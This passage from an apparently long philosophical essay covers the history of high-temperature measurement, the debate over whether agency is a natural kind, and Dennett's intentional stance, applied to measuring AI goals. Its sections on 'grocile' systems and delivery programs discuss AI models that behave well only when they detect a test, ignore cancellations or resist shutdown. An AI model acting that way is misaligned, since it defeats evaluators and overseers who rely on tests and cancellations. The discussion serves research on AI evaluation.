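The potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to know how hot his kilns were, but the trade's terms for heat were too coarse. Copper and cast iron both melt at what workmen called a white heat, though cast iron needs a far hotter fire. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks when fired and seemed to shrink more in a hotter fire. *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer for Measuring the Higher Degrees* (1782) describes his pieces of clay, half an inch across, and a brass channel 24 inches long that narrowed from half an inch to three-tenths. After firing a piece and letting it cool,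 the user slid it down the channel until it stuck. Each tenth of an inch it travelled was one degree. Zero was a red heat fully visible in daylight, and on this scale silver melted at 28 degrees, gold at 32 and cast iron at 130.

The scale was already useful, and Wedgwood used it in his own factories (Embleton, 2023, *Degrees Wedgwood*). But it was, in his words, "in a detached state, not connected with any other". Mercury boiled hundreds of degrees below the heat at which his clay began to shrink, so he could not put the two thermometers in the same fire. To connect them, he chose a piece of silver, which expands when heated and would work in both ranges. *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784) gives the measurements.

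He set the silver to zero on a gauge of its own at 50°F. In boiling water, at 212°F, it had expanded by 8 divisions, so each division was worth 162 ÷ 8, or 20¼°F. At the boiling point of mercury, which everyone then took to be 600°F, it had expanded by 27½ divisions, and 550 ÷ 27½ is exactly 20. The agreement delighted him, and he adopted 20°F per division. Next he heated the silver and some clay pieces together in a large oven, and read both gauges at two different heats:

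- At 66 divisions of silver, the clay stood at 2¼ degrees. The temperature was 50 + 66 × 20 = 1370°F.
- At 92 divisions of silver, the clay stood at 6¼ degrees. The temperature was 50 + 92 × 20 = 1890°F.

Four degrees of clay were therefore worth 520°F, and one degree was worth 130°F. Counting back 2¼ degrees from 1370°F puts the zero of the clay scale at 1077½°F. If *W* is the reading in clay degrees, the conversion is

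*°F = 1077½ + 130 × W*

Silver, which melted at 28 degrees, came out at about 4717°F. The modern value is 1763°F.

### Where the bridge failed

The clay scale's zero was about right, since objects begin to glow visibly in daylight near 1000°F, but 130°F was much too high a value for each degree. If silver melts at 1763°F and at 28 on the clay scale, a clay degree equals about 25°F on average.

Chaldecott (1975), in *Josiah Wedgwood (1730-95)*, finds several faults in Wedgwood's work. Mercury boils at 675°F, not 600°F, so the second measurement should have given nearly 23°F per division of silver. With that figure, the rest of the calculation makes silver melt at about 5350°F, which is even further from the true value. The mistake mattered because it made the two measurements agree. If Wedgwood had got 20¼°F per division from boiling water and nearly 23°F from boiling mercury, he would have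 had reason to suspect that silver does not expand at a constant rate. Its rate of expansion rises with temperature, by perhaps 12 per cent or more over the range he used. He also placed his upper reading at 1890°F, a temperature at which the silver in his gauge would have melted.

Silver accounts for only part of the error. Most of the rest comes from the clay, which shrinks unevenly as the temperature rises, especially just above red heat, where Wedgwood made his comparison. The clay also keeps shrinking while it stays hot, and his pieces were in the oven for hours. He had compared the two scales over four degrees near the bottom of his own, then extended the result up to his hottest furnace, at 160 degrees. Chaldecott also notes that nobody at the time could have shown that the clay was irregular, because that would have required another thermometer for the same range.

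Wedgwood tried to check his measurements with an ice calorimeter, which measures the heat in a body by the amount of ice it melts. He built one after reading a summary of Lavoisier and Laplace's design, but the water froze again inside it and he gave up. The summary had left out a warning that the ice must not be colder than its melting point.

### Why his critics prevailed

Later experimenters rejected Wedgwood's figures, but not because they had a thermometer they knew to be correct. Some used the expansion of platinum, without proof that platinum expands evenly in great heat. Others used calorimeters and had to assume that a hot body gives up the same amount of heat for each degree it cools. Air thermometers rested on a similar assumption about air. Chang judges that each of these standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that their main strength was that they agreed with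 one another. Chaldecott's figures for silver show how far they did:

| Year | Experimenter and method | Melting point of silver (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| 1784 | Wedgwood, clay connected to Fahrenheit's scale by silver | 4717 |
| 1810 | Guyton, clay connected to Fahrenheit's scale by platinum | 1893 |
| 1821 | Daniell, expansion of platinum | 2233 |
| 1827 | Prinsep, alloys graded with an air thermometer | 1830 |
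| 1830 | Daniell, improved instrument | 1873 |
| 1836 | Pouillet, thermocouple calibrated with an air thermometer | 1832 |
| 1879 | Violle, calorimeter | 1749 |
| 1968 | International standard | 1763 |

Prinsep's and Pouillet's figures differ by only two degrees, but both men used air thermometers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Daniell's 1873°F supports their figures better, because he got it from the expansion of a solid bar.

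Agreement between methods could also mislead. Daniell, in *On a New Register-Pyrometer, for Measuring the Expansions of Solids* (1830), reported that cast iron melts at 3479°F, and was pleased to find that two French chemists had got 3164°F with an ice calorimeter. The modern range is 2100 to 2190°F, so two quite different methods had both given results too high by about a thousand degrees or more. Both were still far closer than Wedgwood's 17,977°F, which was enough to show that his standard should be dropped first.

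### Chang's conditions and strategies

Bridgman would have said that Wedgwood had defined a new concept and should have given it a new name. Chang replies that Wedgwood and his readers already assumed that a warm room and a kiln differed in degree of the same property, although nobody could measure it at the heat of a kiln. Without that assumption, there would have been no point in connecting Wedgwood's scale to the thermometer's.

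He therefore separates three meanings of "extending a concept". A *semantic* extension gives the concept some meaning in a new domain, by any means. It is also *operational* if people make it by specifying operations that must have certain results wherever the concept applies. An operational extension is also *metrological* if those operations are a method of measurement. We can sensibly ask whether a new method of measurement is the right one only if the concept already means something in the new domain apart from that method.

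Chang sets two conditions for a good metrological extension. *Conformity* requires the new standard to agree with whatever meaning the concept already has in the new domain. *Overlap* requires the old and new standards to give consistent results wherever both can be used.

A standard can give a good value at one point and still fail on conformity. The French chemist Guyton de Morveau compared Wedgwood's clay with a platinum bar, cut the value of a degree to 62½°F and moved the zero down to 517°F. He also took silver to melt at 22 clay degrees instead of 28, which gave a melting point not far from the modern one. But Wedgwood's zero was a red heat visible in daylight, and Daniell objected that Guyton had placed it below the melting point of lead, which melts without glowing. Wedgwood's own table also had the order of temperatures wrong, with copper melting just below silver. James Prinsep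 complained in *On the Measurement of High Temperatures* that a slight practical acquaintance with metals and crucibles should have exposed this. Wedgwood had got 32 or 33 for copper in his most reliable trial, but deferred to the assay master of the Mint, who got 27.

Chang describes five strategies for meeting the conditions, and Wedgwood tried two of them. His scale of 1782 was a *disconnected extension*, a new standard with no link to the old one. Because the two standards don't overlap, their readings cannot conflict, but nothing shows that the new degrees measure the same quantity as the old ones, or how large they are. The silver made it a *patched* scale, in which an intermediate standard overlaps with the other two. The result depends on the intermediate standard behaving the same way at both ends, and Chang likens Wedgwood's version to a bridge of "three twisted planks held together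 with a few nails".

Using *a single standard for the whole range* would avoid the need to join different standards, but a suitable material is hard to find. Alcohol stays liquid in extreme cold, but at ordinary temperatures its readings agree poorly with those of mercury and air thermometers. Platinum withstands most fires, but it softens at red heat and eventually melts.

*Leapfrogging* means establishing a law in the familiar range and assuming that it holds in the new one. Daniell did this with the expansion of metal bars. In *Further Experiments with a New Register-Pyrometer for Measuring the Expansion of Solids*, he says that he relied most on a comparison with expansion measurements that went up to 572°F, yet he used his instruments to report temperatures several times higher. If the law changes above the tested range, a user can't tell from the instrument's readings.

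*Theoretical unification* uses a theory to explain why each standard works and where it will stop working. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define an absolute temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance, and revised it when James Joule's work changed the theory. This is the most satisfying strategy, but the theory came more than half a century too late for Wedgwood to use. Thomson's definition was also abstract, so he and Joule had to do further experiments to connect it with real gas thermometers.

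### Agreement without a foundation

Chang calls the way these standards supported one another *mutual grounding*. An obvious objection is that this is circular, because if the platinum scale and the ice calorimeter are considered good only because they agree with each other, neither has been shown to be good.

Chang concedes that agreement is not proof but denies that scientists needed proof to make progress. He offers coherence as a guide to building up a concept, "rather than strict justification", and borrows an image from Otto Neurath of the Vienna Circle, in which sailors have to rebuild their ship plank by plank at sea. Cavendish trusted mercury provisionally because it had worked at ordinary temperatures. Others used what he learned to design better tests, some of which could have shown that he was wrong to trust mercury. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. As Granados Mateo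 puts it, the justification comes afterwards, through the success of the corrections that the earlier standards made possible.

In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers without assuming that any of them was correct. He checked whether thermometers of one type agreed with one another when he varied their construction. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of one another. The results showed that "the temperature according to a mercury thermometer" was not one definite number, though they did not show that air thermometers were right.

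The answer seems right to me for physics, where the corrections succeeded. It is less reassuring for anyone still in the middle of the process, who cannot yet know whether the standards that agree with one another are like Pouillet's or like those that misled Daniell about cast iron.

### What a measure of goals would need

Suppose researchers want to measure how strongly the vaccine-delivery system of the previous section pursues its goal. Conformity would require the measure to respect what "goal" already means for such systems. A measure that ranked a fixed timetable above a system that finds its way round closed roads would conflict with that meaning, just as Guyton's placing of red heat below melting lead conflicted with the existing meaning of temperature. It is much harder to say what else the existing meaning of "goal" includes. Building resistance to interference into the measure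 would not resolve the dispute over whether it belongs there, any more than building it into the definition would, so it seems safer to include only comparisons that both sides would accept.

Overlap would require the measure to give the right results for animals and for people, whom we can ask what they want. Tests such as closing a road or offering an easier task work on people as well as machines. A measure based on the connection strengths inside a neural network can't be used on people, so it would need an intermediate case, as silver was for Wedgwood. Existing AI models could be that case because researchers can observe their behavior and examine their internals. But if the comparison covers only short, simple tasks, a conversion that fits those tasks well may be as wrong for a far more capable system as Wedgwood's 130°F per degree was for melting silver.

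Several measures would be better than one, as long as they are unlikely to fail together. Asking a language model what it wants and reading the plans it writes down could both give the same wrong answer if the model learned from human writing how people with goals talk. Gmelin had a similar problem when he checked frozen mercury against a thermometer full of mercury.

The analogy with temperature is weakest when it comes to ranking. Before people had a reliable temperature scale, they could rank many things as hotter or colder by touch, by glow, or by which metals melted, and the rankings mostly agreed. A system's ability can be ranked roughly by how long the tasks it completes would take a skilled person. Strength of goal pursuit is harder to rank. One delivery system might get past ten closed roads and then drop the job for an easier one, while another refuses every easier job but gives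 up at the first closed road. It is not clear which pursues its goal more strongly, or whether the question has an answer.

Physicists also developed a theory of temperature. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that the concept kept its meaning while they redefined it, first through the kinetic theory of particle motion and then through entropy. The entropy definition explained why the earlier ones had worked and applied where the kinetic one did not. Pouillet worked without such a theory, so the lack of one for goals need not stop researchers from starting to extend that concept. But with a theory of heat, we can explain why alcohol and mercury thermometers disagree and correct for it. We have no comparable theory for working out which of two conflicting tests of a goal is wrong, or whether there is a single quantity for them to measure.

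## Is agency a natural kind or a useful convention?

People and animals that pass one test of having a goal usually pass others too. Whether the same is true of an AI system depends on why the results agree in the cases we know. If agency is a natural kind, something causes its signs to occur together, and the same cause may be present in machines. If "agent" is only a convenient label for a mixed collection of things, learning that a machine is an agent tells us nothing beyond the facts we used to classify it as one.

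*Decomposing Agency*, an essay about advanced AI, says that "agency" has no commonly accepted formal definition and that humans are the central case. It says a natural way to think about superintelligent AI is to picture a really smart human and then work out how the AI would differ. Anyone who does this needs a reason to expect a given human feature to carry over to the AI. The feature has to be what philosophers call projectible, meaning that finding it in observed cases gives us reason to expect it in unobserved ones.

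### Green, grue and docile

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the form of an inference can't tell us whether its predicates are projectible, meaning whether observed cases support generalising to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* contrasts two examples. Observing that a piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but observing that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men there are. Even if both generalisations are true, only the first extends to other cases. A spoon would conduct electricity if it were copper, but a waiter wouldn't become a third son by walking into the room. A record of AI systems that have all stopped when told to could be like either example, so it may or may not support the claim that other systems would stop.

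Goodman then invented the word "grue". For some future time *t*:

*x is grue = (someone examines x before t, and x is green) or (nobody examines x before t, and x is blue)*

Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit a gemologist's notebook equally well, but they disagree about the first emerald that anyone examines after *t*. One predicts that it will be green and the other that it will be blue. (No emerald changes colour in this story.)

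We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. Suppose we add "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before *t* and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so they could make the same objection to our word. The two languages are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or definitions gives us a reason to prefer ours.

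We can define a similar predicate for delivery systems. Call a system *grocile* if engineers examine it before *t* and it stops when a dispatcher cancels, or if they don't examine it before *t* and it carries on regardless. Every system that has passed the test so far is both docile and grocile. Grocility seems contrived when *t* is an arbitrary date, but a model that can tell an evaluation from ordinary use could stop when it detects a test and carry on otherwise, which has much the same structure. Testing such a model may affect what it does, whereas examining an emerald has no effect on its colour.

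Goodman's solution was that we prefer the predicate that is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have more often used it, or another word for the same things, to generalize from observed cases to new ones. People have often used "green" this way and never "grue", so we choose "all emeralds are green" when both hypotheses fit the evidence. This describes how we choose predicates, and Goodman did not think we could ask for a deeper justification. "Goal" is as well entrenched as any word in psychology, but it became so through use with people and animals. That history gives us a reason to try it on machines before a newly coined term, but hardly any reason to be confident of the result.

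### Kinds as clusters

Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, based the difference between natural kinds and useful conventions on facts about the world rather than the history of our words. On his account, many natural kinds are clusters of properties that usually occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. He called them homeostatic property clusters, after the way a body keeps its temperature steady. Biological species are the standard example. Most tigers have stripes, have four legs and eat meat, but a tiger with three legs is still a tiger. Common descent and interbreeding keep these properties together, so a zoologist who sees only a tiger's stripes can predict what its teeth are like.

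Philosophers disagree about how widely the cluster theory of natural kinds applies. Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, applied it even to social kinds, provided that they matter to explanation or induction. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, called the theory the best recent contribution to the subject but resisted extending the concept of natural kinds to human kinds.

Agency looks like a cluster. Chai and Railton's seven capacities come in degrees, and no single one of them seems to be the essence of the rest. If we accept Boyd's account, we can construct an argument against projecting agency from animals to AI systems:

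1. We can project from known agents to unobserved ones only if agency is a natural kind.
2. A natural kind needs a mechanism that binds its properties together.
3. In animals, evolution, bodies and needs bind the properties of agency together.
4. Engineers produce AI systems in a different way.
5. Therefore the properties of agency may come apart in AI systems, and finding some of them is not a good reason to expect the others.

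### Does the cluster hold together in machines?

Premise 1 is too strong. We can predict how an exact copy of a tested system will behave without any view about agency. If we know that a system stores a road map and searches it, we can predict that it will find a way round a closed road without calling it an agent. As Norton argues, facts about a particular subject can justify inferences about that subject. The premise is plausible only for inferences that depend on the word "agent", such as "this system is an agent, agents resist interference, so it will resist".

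Some philosophers who otherwise favor cluster accounts of kinds criticize premise 2. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for kinds to play their role in science, and that what matters is the stability of the cluster. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that Boyd's clusters are what some natural kinds consist of, not a definition of what it is to be a natural kind. Electrons seem to support both views, since every electron has the same mass and charge, and we can predict that the next one will too without appealing to a mechanism that binds those properties together.

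So premise 2 is probably false of kinds in general, but this is less helpful for AI systems that nobody has built. Physicists can do without a mechanism for electrons because they have found the same mass and charge in an enormous range of conditions. We have no such record for future AI systems, so we have few possible reasons to expect the cluster to hold in a new system other than a mechanism that we understand and expect to operate there.

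Premise 3 is true of some properties more than others. Desmond and Huneman's *The Ontology of Organismic Agency* explains how evolution can link sensing to flexible response. For example, bryozoans, tiny colonial animals that live in water, grow defensive spines when they detect chemicals from sea slugs. The biologist Anthony Bradshaw pointed out in 1965 that such flexibility can give organisms an advantage when conditions change within a generation, differ over short distances or vary a great deal.

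Animals' needs explain why self-preservation accompanies the pursuit of goals. An animal that neglects food and danger soon dies, whatever else it pursues, so almost every animal we have watched pursuing anything has also looked after itself. Evolution favours self-preservation directly, whether or not an animal works out that it must survive to reach its other goals. A delivery program does not starve if it fails to protect itself. The cause that linked self-preservation to goals in animals may therefore be missing in AI systems, which matters for the prediction that they will resist being switched off.

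Even in animals, the capacities associated with agency do not always occur together. The sphex wasp persists without looking for another method, and the sponge larva steers towards light without planning. If evolution produced creatures with some of these capacities but not others, we should not be surprised to find the same elsewhere.

Whether engineers produce AI systems "in a different way", as premise 4 says, depends partly on how finely we distinguish mechanisms. Craver, in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention partly determines which mechanisms define a kind and when two mechanisms count as the same. Evolution and training both keep what succeeds, so a broad description groups them together. A more detailed description separates them, because evolution works through organisms that survive and reproduce, while training adjusts connection strengths. We can choose either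 description, but the choice doesn't affect which properties training will cause to occur together.

Language models raise another doubt about premise 4, because they learn from text that human agents wrote. They might acquire much of the human cluster of traits by imitation, without the bodies and needs that originally held it together. The people they imitate would include both those who defy orders and those who obey them.

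### A system with half the cluster

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook describes an AI system that already has some of the cluster's properties without the others. After surveying several disciplines, Crook distinguishes eight dimensions of agency and applies them to a neural network that chooses videos on a platform like YouTube. Engineers train the network by reinforcement learning to maximise the time users spend watching.

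| Dimension | Meaning | The video recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably brings about certain outcomes in varied contexts | High |
| Structural coherence | Its parts cooperate | High |
| Learning | Its behaviour depends on experience | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | Its behaviour depends on context | Moderate to high |
| Autonomy | Starts actions without outside prompting | Low to moderate |
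| Temporal coherence | Coordinates earlier and later actions | Low to moderate |
| Reflexivity | Reflects on its own goals and reasons | Very low |
| Embodiment | Has a physical body in an environment | Very low |

The scores are rough estimates, and the high score for goal-directedness is based on the training objective, which is weaker evidence than watching the system get around obstacles. But the overall profile is unlike that of a person, a bacterium or an industrial robot, and someone who inferred the lower half of the table from the upper half would be badly wrong.

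People recognise agents mainly by their bodies, self-propelled movement and persistence over time. The recommender lacks most of these signs, but it has several of the capacities that make an opponent hard to deal with. Crook thinks this combination helps explain digital addiction, because users don't notice that something is working against their plans.

Engineers can also add properties that a system lacks. Putting a language model inside software that gives it a memory, tools and a long task raises its temporal coherence and autonomy. Engineers do this because customers want work done without supervision, so demand may keep the cluster of properties together where biology does not.

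One could defend the projection by generalising this point and arguing that any process that selects for success will hold the same cluster together. To deliver vaccine despite floods and strikes, a system has to keep track of the roads, compare routes and persist, whether evolution or a company produced it. This is the best reply to the argument, and it works for any capacities the task requires. But by Bradshaw's reasoning, training will favour flexibility only if conditions vary, so a fixed timetable may do just as well if no road ever closes during training.

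The reply also has to work for each capacity separately. Finding another route when a road closes helps a system deliver vaccine. Continuing after a delivery is cancelled earns more reward only if the training procedure rewards completing cancelled deliveries. If the procedure penalises this, selection for success will produce a system that reroutes around closed roads but stops when told to, unless the system has come to value delivery more than the reward. An argument from success can therefore support a close analogy between animals and machines for one capacity and undermine it for another.

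### Is rationality like momentum or like fitness?

Instead of relying on animals, some people who expect future AI systems to be agents hope for a general theory of rational agency that would cover any mind, much as mechanics covers any moving body. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo called the mindset behind this hope "realism about rationality" and explained it by comparing two scientific concepts.

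Realists about rationality think that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can describe momentum with precise equations and use them to prove things. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but biologists have no simple equation that gives an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because that would require describing almost the whole organism and its environment. Ngo thinks that reasoning and intelligence are more like fitness, partly because intelligence in humans, animals and neural networks is so messy.

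The comparison matters most for extreme cases. We can call one animal fitter than another without supposing there is such a thing as a perfectly fit animal. Ngo suspects that "perfectly rational" is similar, and that some concepts become incoherent when we extrapolate them far enough. Imagining a much smarter agent with a person's beliefs and goals might be like using Newton's physics where relativity applies, which works well except in special cases, or it might be like a caveman trying to reason about outer space. Ngo later wrote that the core disagreement was over how much we can learn about the AI systems people are worried about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence.

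A defender of mathematical research on rational agency replied that the research does not depend on the answer. He agreed that rationality is probably closer to fitness, but biologists still study fitness and have built further theories on it, including the theory of how evolution favours helping relatives. On this view, similarities among minds need explaining, just as similarities among animals did before Darwin. Another defender compared the subject to cryptography, which might have looked too messy for theory in the 1960s but now relies on it.

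A sceptic in the same discussion accepted that an imprecise theory can be useful, but doubted that one could build much on top of it. Programmers can write "x + y" without thinking about circuits, and stack one layer of software on another, because addition in a computer almost never fails. A theory of rationality that is only roughly right might support conclusions about closely related matters but become unreliable after a few more steps of reasoning. The defender agreed that this described their disagreement fairly.

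The reply successfully defends the research, but the sceptic's point is more directly relevant to prediction. Fitness is a respectable concept, but knowing that a beetle is fit tells us little about what it will do on an island with different predators. If rationality is like this, knowing that a future AI system is a rational agent will not let us predict much about it unless we also know about its training and circumstances.

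### Agency and personal identity

In *Agency is not a natural kind (and why that might matter for alignment)*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, SJ Beard rejects the idea of a single ideal of agency. Beard accepts that "agent" is a very useful word, but objects to treating agents as a fundamentally different type of thing and utility maximisation as what real agents do. On that view, every actual agent looks like an imperfect version of the ideal, and it becomes natural to assume that more advanced agents will come closer to it. Beard thinks agency is built up from other things, such as modelling oneself and processing information, and could go on developing without approaching any such ideal. Money-pump arguments, in which agents with inconsistent preferences can lose money for nothing, do not persuade Beard otherwise.

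In the comments, Beard traces the argument to the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit held that identity over time is not a further fact beyond the physical and psychological connections between earlier and later stages of a person's life. The phrase "the same person" summarizes those connections well in ordinary cases but can fail in strange ones. If a machine made two exact copies of someone and destroyed the original, we could know everything about the connections and still wonder which copy was the original person, but Parfit thought there would be nothing left to discover. Beard says the same of agency. When we ask whether a system is an agent, we really want to know how it makes decisions and acts on them, and the word "agent" may mislead us about systems unlike ourselves.

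Commenters raised several objections:

- **The standard for a natural kind is unclear.** One commenter preferred a view associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, on which agency qualifies if it is useful within science, as many biological concepts are. Beard replied that a natural kind needs a clear boundary, or a clear property that things have to some extent. Beard added, disarmingly, that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either.
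- **Utility maximisation is not central to agency.** Several commenters thought that Beard had criticised a theory of rationality and left agency itself untouched. Beard partly conceded this, but thought that people often assume without saying so that agents will try to become rational.
- **Evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a natural concept.** This is a version of the argument from success. Beard answered that evolution often settles for solutions that are merely good enough, and that reinforcement learning is probably better at optimising but still imperfect.
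- **Companies will build goal-directed systems anyway.** Such systems could make a great deal of money, so people who worry about safety can't afford to ignore them. Beard agreed that the incentives exist but regarded them as only half the story.

Beard and Boyd need not contradict each other. Boyd's clusters can have blurred edges, so agency could be a natural kind by his standard but not by Beard's. The objection about utility maximisation is stronger, because someone can give up the idea of an ideal maximiser and still expect AI systems to pursue goals imperfectly, as animals do. That would be enough to create some of the dangers people fear.

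Beard's most original point is that how people label AI systems might affect how later systems behave. The physicist Leo Szilard is said to have told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. This was good safety advice, and describing the uranium this way did not change how it behaved. But descriptions of AI systems as ruthlessly pursuing goals can end up in the training data of later systems, and might help make those systems fit the description. Hacking made a similar observation about people, who change in response to how others classify them. If language models do so too, a generalisation about AI agents could be true partly because so many people had written it down.

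### The beaver's dam

If agency is not a natural kind, perhaps we are free to extend the word wherever it is useful. In *Conceptual engineering and conceptual extension in science*, Boucher (2022) uses cases from biology and psychology to explore how one might defend this sort of freedom.

An organism's phenotype is its set of observable characteristics, as distinct from its genes, and biologists had traditionally taken it to stop at the organism's skin. In 1982 Richard Dawkins proposed that a beaver's dam belongs to the phenotype of the beaver's genes, just as its teeth and tail do. The genes affect the dam, and the dam helps the genes get into the next generation. Dawkins said that he was offering "a way of seeing facts". He proposed dropping the words "within the organism" from the definition, and did not claim any new discovery about dams.

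Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar proposal about the mind. If a phone number stored in my phone plays the same part in my life as one I have memorised, they see no good reason to say that I know only the second. Their opponents agree about what the phone does but deny that it is part of my mind.

Boucher points out that people who disagree about whether *A* is an *F* may share a definition of *F* and disagree about *A*, or they may agree about *A* and disagree about the definition. A realist thinks that at most one of the rival definitions of "phenotype" can be correct, because the structure of the world determines which, if any, is correct. A conventionalist thinks that no definition is more correct than another, and that we should ask which is more useful.

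The choice still isn't arbitrary. Following the philosopher Amie Thomasson, Boucher suggests identifying what a concept is for and then asking which version serves that purpose better. The concept of the extended phenotype might be worth using because it helps us simplify our classifications, notice what matters in evolution, or think of hypotheses that nobody would otherwise have thought of. Facts about beavers are relevant to whether it does any of these things.

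Suppose engineers have studied an existing delivery program thoroughly and know when it reroutes, when it gives up and what it does after a cancellation. One engineer calls it an agent and another calls it a route planner. Since they expect the same behavior from it, they can treat the choice of word as a convention and ask which is more helpful to their colleagues.

Biologists already knew what beavers' dams were like when Dawkins proposed a new label for them, but people who argue about AI systems that nobody has built have no agreed facts to relabel. If one of them says that a future program will be an agent and concludes that it will ignore cancellations, they are using the label to predict a fact. Boucher notes that, if Dawkins is right, the old and new concepts of phenotype yield the same predictions, so greater predictive power can't be a reason to adopt the new one. But a use of "agent"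 that yields predictions its critics reject leads to different predictions from theirs.

Boucher's method can still help here. If we want a concept of agent that predicts what unfamiliar machines will do, then by Thomasson's standard the best version is the one that predicts well, and we can only find out which one that is by observing the machines. Until then, a conventionalist may use the word "agent" to come up with hypotheses, such as that a machine might ignore cancellations, as a determined person would. Such a guess is a good reason to run a test, but it can't replace the result.

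### Do bacteria make choices?

Biologists already extend the language of agency to genes, organisms and even natural selection. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, defines this habit as modelling an entity or a process as though it made choices to achieve a goal. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls it "something of a trap", often useful for generating ideas but apt to mislead and hard to stop. Daniel Dennett replied that he had expected Godfrey-Smith to give many embarrassing examples and found none. Veit agrees that the warning needed a stronger case, and tries to supply one.

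Veit also separates talk of choices from talk of functions. A heart is for pumping blood, not for making a beating sound, because natural selection favoured hearts for their pumping. Most philosophers of biology accept that explanation, which involves no choice. Describing an organism as choosing is a further claim that needs its own justification. Likewise, we can explain what part of a delivery program is for by saying why its engineers or its training kept it, but this does not show that the program chooses.

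Desmond and Huneman ask what biologists are committed to when they explain behaviour by an organism's goals. They count a system as an agent if it has a purpose, maximises the achievement of that purpose as its environment changes, and is itself a cause of that achievement. The last condition is meant to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. They then compare three interpretations.

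The most common interpretation treats goals as shorthand. Stags fight for mates because stags that did not fight left fewer descendants, and we could in principle explain the fighting this way without mentioning what any stag wants. If "the vaccine system wants to deliver" is shorthand in the same way, it must be short for some account of the system's training, and before training there is no history for it to abbreviate. A second interpretation treats purposes as real features of the world that explanations must include. Someone who accepts it still needs evidence that a particular machine has a purpose.

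Desmond and Huneman prefer a third interpretation, inspired by Kant. They think that biologists can't do without agency in their explanations, and that attempts to replace it have mostly not succeeded so far. But they don't regard agency as a feature of the world in the way that mass is. They think we can't help seeing organisms as agents because we are rational agents ourselves. If they are right, our strong impression that a machine is pursuing something may be better evidence of how we think than of what the machine will do next.

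The philosopher Carrie Figdor thinks that when biologists write that a plant or a bacterium "decides" or "prefers", they mean it literally, and that the words apply to these organisms as they do to us. One of her reasons is that scientists have used the same mathematical models for decisions in fruit flies and in people. Her view makes it much easier to extend psychological words to machines. But if a bacterium can literally prefer something, then preferring can't require foresight or a dislike of being interrupted. Applying the word to more kinds of thing means we can infer less about any of them from the word alone.

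### Agency as a social relation

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, in ways that vary with the observer and the situation. They think the views above are wrong to look for it in the organism or the machine. In some languages, such as Samoan, grammar can give clues to whether a speaker regards someone as an active cause. In one experiment they describe, some participants treated a chatbot as an agent and others did not. Timaite and Castelle conclude that it is nonsense to speak of an AI model's "increasing agency", as though a model contained a certain amount of it.

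They also see a motive for such talk, since a company can more easily shift the blame for harm its model causes if the public regards the model as an agent. People do have to decide who is responsible when a cancelled delivery goes ahead anyway, and inspecting the program won't settle that question.

By contrast, whether the vaccine system stops when the dispatcher cancels does not depend on the observer. How people think of such a system may still affect what it does, since a company that sees it as a capable agent may give it permissions it would never give a timetable.

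## Attributing goals from behaviour and predicting new situations

We often predict what something will do by asking what it wants, without first deciding what kind of thing it is. A chess player who leaves a queen undefended against a computer expects the computer to take it, and is usually right. Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief and desire on this habit. If the theory is correct, we can find out whether an existing AI system has goals by watching its behaviour. But the claims people most want to make about AI concern situations in which nobody has observed the system.

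### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as when we calculate how a rock will slide down a slope. From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and assume that the thing will work as its designer intended, which is how most people deal with their computers. The third is the intentional stance. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, quotes Dennett's instructions for it, which come to four steps:

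1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Suppose the vaccine-delivery system receives a traffic report that a bridge has closed. We attribute to it the belief that the bridge is closed and the desire to reach the hospital, so we predict that it will take the tunnel.

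Dennett held that to have beliefs and desires is just to be "a system whose behavior is reliably predictable via the intentional strategy". The system has a particular belief if the most predictive interpretation of it includes that belief. On this view, even a thermostat has a few beliefs, though they have little definite content. Its "belief" that the room is too cold could equally be about the water level in a tank if someone connected it to different equipment. A household robot with cameras would notice such a change and adjust, which leaves far fewer interpretations that fit.

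Dennett thought that how well the intentional stance predicts something is an objective fact, so having a goal is not just a matter of opinion. He imagined Martians who could predict human beings particle by particle and so would not need to credit us with beliefs. He thought they would still be missing a real pattern in our behaviour. He had no serious doubt that this pattern exists, but he left open whether anything in the brain has a matching structure.

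*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, the view that a system has a belief if it can be interpreted as having it, from a version that adds further conditions. The pure version may credit thermometers with beliefs and desires, which is one reason to add conditions. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung accepts Dennett's test as a minimum for having goals, but thinks it excludes more than one might expect. A pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state, but a chess program passes.

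### Why should the prediction carry over?

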